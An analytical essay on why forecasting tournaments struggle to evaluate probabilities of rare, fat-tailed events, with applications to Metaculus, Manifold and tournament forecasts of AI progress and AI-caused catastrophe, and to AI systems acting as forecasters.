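Suppose a forecaster answers 400 independent questions about events that each have a true probability of 1%. On average 4 of the events will happen, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2. Someone who said 0.5% each time would expect 2 events, and someone who said 2% would expect 8. If 4 events happened, that would not be strong evidence against either forecast.

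To get the standard error down to a fifth of the probability, a researcher would need about 60 questions for events with a 30% chance, 2,500 for events with a 1% chance and 25,000 for events with a 0.1% chance. Real tournaments would need more, because their questions aren't independent and a single war could decide dozens of them.

Taleb and colleagues understated this problem in 2022. The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1−p)/n), which shrinks much more slowly than 1/n. They wrote that an estimate of a tail survival function from n observations has an error of o(1/n), meaning that the error shrinks faster than 1/n. For a probability of 1%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points after 400 observations and 0.1 points after 10,000, whereas 1/n is 0.25 points and then 0.01. The correction strengthens the case against relying on tournaments for rare events, because it shows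 that the yes-or-no question is harder than Taleb and colleagues suggested.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. Someone who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% worsens their expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is stricter. Its expected cost for the same mistake is

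0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for rare, high-impact events, but it can't make up for a shortage of outcomes. On the 400 questions above, a forecaster who always said 0.1% would get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1% if two or fewer events happened, and there is about a 24% chance of that. With the log score, the less accurate forecaster would still come out ahead about 9% of the time.

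Mixing rare events with ordinary questions makes skill on the rare ones even harder to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess on the other questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but lowers their Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, with an average of about 0.10.

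Other scores treat a missed disaster differently from a false alarm. For earthquakes, *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) suggests X log q + 1 − q, where q is the forecast and X is 1 if there is an earthquake and 0 if there isn't. Forecasters who raise their estimate from one in a million to one in ten lose almost a tenth of their reward when there is no earthquake. If there is one, their penalty is the log of ten instead of the log of a million. The score is proper and suits warnings well. But saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% lowers the expected score by 0.014, the same as with the log score, so it doesn't solve the sample-size problem.

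Prizes can make matters worse. The 2020 forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* points out that when only the top few win, entrants may do best by exaggerating their forecasts. A commenter from the forecasting site Metaculus replied that more than 20 questions would probably be enough to prevent this. That may be true for events of moderate probability, but with 20 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case the prize goes to whoever gave the lowest probabilities.

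Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened can reward those who exaggerate the risk. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecaster with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the best forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. People make the same mistake when they praise someone for predicting the last crash without counting that person's false alarms.

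### Forecasting the whole distribution

Lerch and colleagues recommend asking for the whole distribution and using a proper score that gives more weight to extreme values. The continuous ranked probability score, commonly used for distributions, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and a weighted version can give high thresholds more influence. Yes-or-no questions about different thresholds therefore provide part of a full distribution. For example, a forecaster who gives the chances of more than 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths has given three points on a survival function.

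Even so, the far tail remains a problem. Allen and colleagues proved that using several proper scoring rules together doesn't overcome the limit that Brehmer and Strokorb found.

The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Taleb's criticism of single-number forecasts, saying that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Taleb and colleagues replied that the situation was worse, because a distribution built only from past events misses the extremes. They prefer to estimate the tail index, which they say becomes apparent "rather rapidly". Their pandemic data don't support this, since the standard error of 1/α was about a third of the estimate.

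In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated 586 quantities. Each expert gave a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The percentage errors of the medians were so fat-tailed that their average didn't stabilise as he added more forecasts.

Cooke also reports an earlier comparison of 49 expert panels. Averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. Combining their full distributions and taking the median of the result reduced this to 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2. The first figure is so large partly because percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero. Cooke (2026) concludes in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts should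 combine experts' distributions rather than their single-number estimates.

These results support Taleb on single-number forecasts and Tetlock on the value of scoring forecasts. But they don't show that experts can judge extremes, because a 90% range tests only the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are much less extreme than a 1-in-1,000 event.

### Redesigning tournaments for existential risk

Karger and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. The most important questions may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may have little to do with the danger. Forecasters also have little practice with probabilities below 1%.

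One of their proposals is to let forecasters state the sizes that correspond to given probabilities, such as the number of deaths that has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. This would produce the kind of distribution Taleb asks for, but he showed in 2023 that a modest error in a small probability can become an enormous error in the corresponding size.

Karger and colleagues also want forecasters to look for early events that would change their estimate of a later catastrophe. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the estimated risk of extinction, but they put its chance at perhaps less than 1 in 100,000. A naval skirmish that killed a few people might have a chance of 1% to 10%, but would barely change the estimate. The best questions lie between these extremes. To find them, they divide the difference between the average forecasts of the catastrophe with and without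 the early event by the typical disagreement among forecasters. This measures how informative forecasters believe the event would be, and those beliefs could all be wrong.

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that cannot be resolved soon. Two teams of accurate forecasters try to predict each other's median answer, so they get feedback within days instead of decades. In earlier work, Karger and others found that this often produced forecasts about as accurate as those of people predicting the events directly. That evidence comes from short-term questions, however, and Karger and colleagues concede that two teams may agree because they share misconceptions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method on long-range questions.

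They refuse, however, to penalise forecasters more for underestimating a risk than for overestimating it. They want policymakers to allow for the greater harm of a missed catastrophe after receiving the forecasts, because forecasters who exaggerate would lose credibility. In their illustration, policy choices that would normally cut a 10% risk of extinction to 8% might cut it to 5.7% if all their methods were used together, but they say these numbers are guesswork.

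## What the dispute means for forecasting questions about AI

Metaculus and similar sites publish forecasts on AI questions that range from benchmark scores to human extinction. Taleb's objection is much stronger for questions where the loss people care about grows with the size of the outcome. He argues mainly from finance, epidemics and war, so applying his objection to AI extends it. Tetlock made the connection to AI himself, as a co-author of the report on a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity.

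### Outcomes, measurements and losses

Some outcomes are yes or no by nature. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts on policy questions, asked whether the US government would introduce new or expanded restrictions explicitly aimed at developing frontier AI models, the most capable ones, by 31 July 2026. Its forecasters gave this a 13% chance. On Metaculus in the second half of 2026, forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work, would be part of a for-profit corporation. A probability is a complete forecast of whether such an event happens, but a chipmaker also needs to know how strict the restrictions would be, because its losses depend on that. Taleb made the same distinction for elections when he set aside the economic effects of the result.

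Extinction is a special case because a yes answer leaves no uncertainty about how many people die. Another Metaculus question reads "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", and forecasters put the chance at 1%. But a 1% forecast is still hard to check, and if humans did go extinct, nobody would be left to reward the forecasters who had given a higher number.

Other questions concern a measured quantity, such as "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?" ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. The median forecast was 96.5%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. Taleb's mathematics matters little here because a score can't exceed 100%. The consequences of the ability behind the score have no such limit, but forecasting them would require a separate question.

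Arrival dates are harder to classify. For "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", the median forecast was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A government preparing safeguards mainly fears an early arrival, and there is a limit to how early that can be. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may lose more with each year of delay, so it is most exposed to a very late arrival. A yes-or-no question about arrival before 2031 would leave out most of that company's risk.

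Taleb's objection is strongest for questions about whether harm will pass a threshold. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. They gave a 40% chance to an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, up from the 25% that Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, noted a year earlier. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* stood at 25% in May 2026 for more than $100 million in damage during the year. A yes on any of these questions could mean a loss just above the threshold or one thousands of times larger.

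If losses follow a power law, the two Metaculus forecasts together imply a value for α. Forecasters consider the second event half as likely as the first. Its dollar threshold is 200 times as high, which implies an α of about 0.13, and its death threshold is ten times as high, which implies about 0.3. Allowing for several incidents before 2032 raises these figures to about 0.2 and 0.5. Both are still far below 1, so the expected loss would be infinite. Forecasters probably didn't mean that. Each question can resolve yes on either deaths or dollars, and people may have answered one question without looking at the other.

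### How Metaculus scores numbers and dates

On questions about a number or a date, Metaculus forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible answers. The site combines their distributions and displays the median, the quartiles and any probability beyond the end of the range. In an older copy of the question on general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), 1.7% of the probability fell after 25 December 2199.

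Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the right answer. If a flat forecast has a density of 1 everywhere, it scores 0, and a forecast with a density of 5 at the right answer scores ln 5, or about 1.6. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast "consequential tail events".

Two of Metaculus's rules work against that aim. One adds 0.01 to every density to prevent extreme scores. Suppose an outcome lands far in the tail, where one forecaster had a density of 0.0001 and another had 0.000001. Without the addition, their scores would differ by ln 100, or about 4.6. With it, they differ by about 0.01, so forecasters gain almost nothing from describing a remote tail accurately.

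Metaculus applies the other rule when the answer falls outside the range, scoring the forecast like a yes-or-no question based only on the total probability beyond that end. If a question about damage had a range up to $100 billion, a loss of $101 billion and a loss of $10 trillion would produce the same score. The numeric format therefore answers Taleb's objection within the range but not above it, where a fat-tailed loss may have much of its expected value. Raising the upper limit would help, provided forecasters had some basis for assigning probabilities across the added range.

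### A billion-dollar incident

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an AI incident that costs more than $1 billion, and that losses above this level follow a power law. The formula for tail expectation then gives the expected loss from such incidents, and the power law gives the chance of losses above higher thresholds.

| α | Expected loss | Chance of over $10 billion | Chance of over $100 billion | Share of expected loss from incidents over $100 billion |
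|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.2 billion | 0.10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1.5 | $0.3 billion | 0.32% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1.16 | $0.73 billion | 0.69% | about 1 in 2,100 | 48% |

Knowing that the first probability was exactly 10% wouldn't let a forecaster tell these cases apart, even though the expected loss in the last case is more than three times that in the first. Adding a question at $10 billion helps distinguish them.

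Forecasts at more thresholds also narrow the range of possible expected losses, without any assumption about a power law. The chance of exceeding a given loss cannot rise as the loss grows, so for any loss between two thresholds, it must lie between the forecasts for those thresholds. If α is 1.5 and any loss above $100 billion is counted as $100 billion, the $1 billion question alone would allow an expected loss anywhere from $0.1 billion to $10 billion. Correct forecasts at $1, $2, $5, $10, $20, $50 and $100 billion would narrow this to between $0.20 billion and $0.43 billion, and the true figure is $0.28 billion. A set of yes-or-no questions can therefore provide much of the information about size that Taleb says a single question lacks.

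The expected loss from incidents above $100 billion is still missing, and at α = 1.16 that is almost half the total. To tell an α of 1.5 from one of 1.16 at that threshold, forecasters would have to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of about 1 in 2,100. Even 1,000 independent cases would probably include no such loss. The chance of seeing none is about 90% under the first probability and 62% under the second. Forecasters couldn't enter either probability on Metaculus, which accepts nothing below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions. At α = 1.16, the probability of exceeding a loss threshold is below that limit for any threshold above about $53 billion.

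A forecast's expected value can depend almost entirely on its top band, as a small Manifold market shows. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* divides the harm that AI might cause within three days into bands. The top band, above 100,000 deaths or $100 billion, had a probability of 5%, and the site displayed an expected value of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Even if every outcome in the lower bands were at its band's upper limit, those bands would contribute less than 6 of the 142. The rest depends on the average harm in the top band, which must be roughly 2.8 million deaths or $2.8 trillion to produce the displayed figure. Only three people had traded, so the forecast means little, but a larger crowd would face the same problem with an open-ended band.

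Existing questions are also hard to combine because their deadlines and definitions differ. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects forecasts for increasingly large disasters. The forecast for $1 trillion in damage before 2070 was 44%, higher than the forecast for a smaller disaster with an earlier deadline. *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system*, a proposed group of questions on Metaculus, avoids this by using a single deadline of 2050 for thresholds from 100 to 1 million deaths. It was still awaiting a moderator's approval and had no forecasts.

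### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his collaborators ran a large tournament on such risks in 2022, using some of the methods that Karger and colleagues had proposed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked with others from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

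*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

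Taleb's objection applies less to these thresholds than to the one in the billion-dollar example, because the worst possible toll is only ten times the 10% threshold. If we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, the expected share of humanity killed in an AI catastrophe is between 0.6% and 2.1% for superforecasters and between 3.9% and 12% for experts. These ranges allow for any death toll in a catastrophe short of extinction, and they don't overlap, so the two groups disagree mainly about probability.

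By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three of these questions are about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
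|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, which suggests that a good record on political questions may not carry over to AI. But the four outcomes reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better result on AI may therefore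 be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The Institute explains that this rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

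None of this tests whether anyone can estimate the severity of an AI disaster, because benchmark scores have a ceiling and winning a gold medal is a yes-or-no outcome. Testing that would require forecasts of the losses from AI incidents, and enough incidents to compare the actual losses with the forecasts. The next group of answers is due in 2030. It includes another yes-or-no question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%.

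### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts like these at much lower cost. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Some of the questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the others from data such as economic statistics and share prices. The benchmark has used yes-or-no questions graded by Brier score, but the Institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 about quantiles, the values that an outcome has a stated chance of exceeding.

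Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. The Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that no human or AI entrant had reliably beaten the market prices that came with many of the questions. Matching superforecasters on this benchmark may therefore require little more than using those prices well.

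Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

This tournament includes numeric questions as well as yes-or-no ones. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the bots trailed by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions but led by 3.47 on 21 numeric ones, though both samples are small. A typical numeric question asked for Tesla's worldwide deliveries in one quarter, which were very unlikely to be ten times the usual level. Forecasting such quantities well is evidence of skill with ordinary distributions, but not with fat-tailed ones.

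AI systems can also improve their average score on a benchmark that barely tests their skill on rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a year's improvement of 0.015 Brier points, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for Grok 4.20. Underestimating a 1% risk tenfold would worsen the expected Brier score by a tiny fraction of that, so an AI system could match superforecasters' average score while making the same error about every rare disaster.

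AI progress remains hard for both human and AI forecasters to predict. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI has since solved one. De Neufville (2026) connects Tetlock's research with the new systems in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with a company that builds AI agents and describes them as close to human performance, which he had doubted a year earlier.

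In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the chance of catastrophic events. For comparison, it cites an expert panel's estimate that the chance of a catastrophe involving AI was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. AI models could estimate the chance of passing a dozen thresholds almost as easily as one, so forecasting a whole survival function would take little extra work. But forecasters would have no more disasters to check those estimates against. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will fit a forecast of 0.03% or 3% almost as well as one of 0.3%.
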